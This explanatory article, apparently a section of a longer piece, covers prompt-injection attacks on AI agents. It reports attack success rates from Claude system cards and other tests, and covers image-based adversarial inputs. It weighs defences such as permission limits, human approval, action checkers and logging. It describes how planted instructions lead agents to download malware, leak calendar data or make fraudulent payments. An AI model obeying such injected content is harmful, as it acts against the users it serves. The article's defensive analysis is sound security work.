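In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported that the largest gains over the earlier Opus 4.8 in agent tests were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The article also reports that in a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

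These rates are very low, but with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. A product's rate may also depend partly on added safeguards. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic tested the model without added safeguards, with the old ones, and with improved ones.

Attack success rates can vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate still reached 57.1%.

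If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have passed 80% within ten attempts. The slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed almost every time in others. A third party who puts up a poster may get only one chance with each passer-by, so the first-attempt rate is more relevant. The rate after repeated attempts matters more for an attacker who can keep revising a web page.

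These figures are weak evidence about attacks through images. One of Anthropic's system cards has separate sections for injection in coding, computer use and browser use, but none for images. Assistants that use a computer often work from screenshots, so the tests may well include instructions the model receives as pixels, but we can't tell from a combined rate whether the model resists these as well as it resists typed text. A model that resists written instructions may also still be vulnerable to a computed pattern, which need not contain any instruction.

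An attack success rate doesn't measure how often this training makes a model ignore instructions the user wants it to follow. To measure this, developers would also need to test the model on harmless documents and pictures that contain legitimate instructions.

Warning the model about attacks takes almost no effort, but it helps little against images computed to mislead it. Malik and colleagues told models that a picture might have been altered, or definitely had been. Under strong attacks, the warnings helped only marginally with the ordinary encoder. This is unsurprising, because the language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder. The warnings helped more when the encoder was already resistant to attacks.

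### Limiting what the software will do

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker doesn't have. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He therefore recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model and that limit what the system can do no matter how an attacker influences the model.

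One simple rule is to limit the model's permissions to those of whoever supplied the material it is processing. If an assistant opens a picture emailed by a stranger, it should have no more access to the user's files than the stranger does. The rule works equally well against adversarial patches and written instructions, because the software blocks the action without having to recognise the attack.

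This rule makes the assistant less useful, though it doesn't make the model's answers less accurate. For example, the assistant might no longer be able to read a supplier's invoice and pay it in one step. According to The Record, the person who proposed the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Software can also ask the user to confirm an action before carrying it out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced with international partners, describes an email assistant that downloads malicious software because of instructions in a message. CyberScoop reports that the guidance calls for human approval of high-impact actions and for the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. If the model decided, an attacker who had misled it could also get it to classify a bank transfer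 as routine.

Asking the user for confirmation could have stopped the calendar leak from Gemini CLI, but it works less well when the harm is hard to see. In the InkJect demonstration, a developer would have had to notice an unwanted administrator account among the changes to a website. If the software asks too often, people may also start approving requests without reading them.

A system can also compare each proposed action with the user's request, using a checker that never receives the image. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page and the assistant, misled by a picture on it, tries to send an email. The checker can block the email because the user did not ask for one. A patch or an instruction in the picture cannot influence the checker directly, but the attacker's words might still reach it if the assistant copies them into the proposed action.

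This check fails when the action matches the request but the details are wrong. If a user asks the assistant to pay a photographed invoice and an attack has changed the account number the model reads, the payment still matches the request. Only the picture or another record of the supplier's account would reveal the error. The check is also weaker for vague requests such as "deal with this", which give it little to compare the action with.

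David C also recommends keeping detailed records of the model's inputs, outputs and attempted actions. Attackers often need several attempts, so a series of failed actions may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

These limits apply only to actions, so they don't protect a person who relies on a false answer. If a model calls a melanoma benign because of one word in the corner of the image, no permission setting will correct the diagnosis. A doctor would need independent evidence, such as their own examination or a biopsy.

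### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

David C doubts that prompt injection can be stopped completely and advises organisations to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. The National Cyber Security Centre later advised that an agent is not ready for deployment if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and give them only low-risk tasks.

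The Decoder's headline is more optimistic and suggests that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but the article also notes that OpenAI said in December that the problem might never be fully solved.

The test results don't settle the disagreement, because a very low success rate doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail. A language model doesn't strictly separate commands from data the way a database does, so a new wording might work even after thousands of others have failed. The low rates still matter when a company decides what an assistant is allowed to do. A 2% attack success rate after 15 attempts may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to check, but not for one that can transfer money without approval.

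David C's greater worry is that developers will add language models to most applications before they design for this risk. Attackers were exploiting SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites had adopted the available protections.
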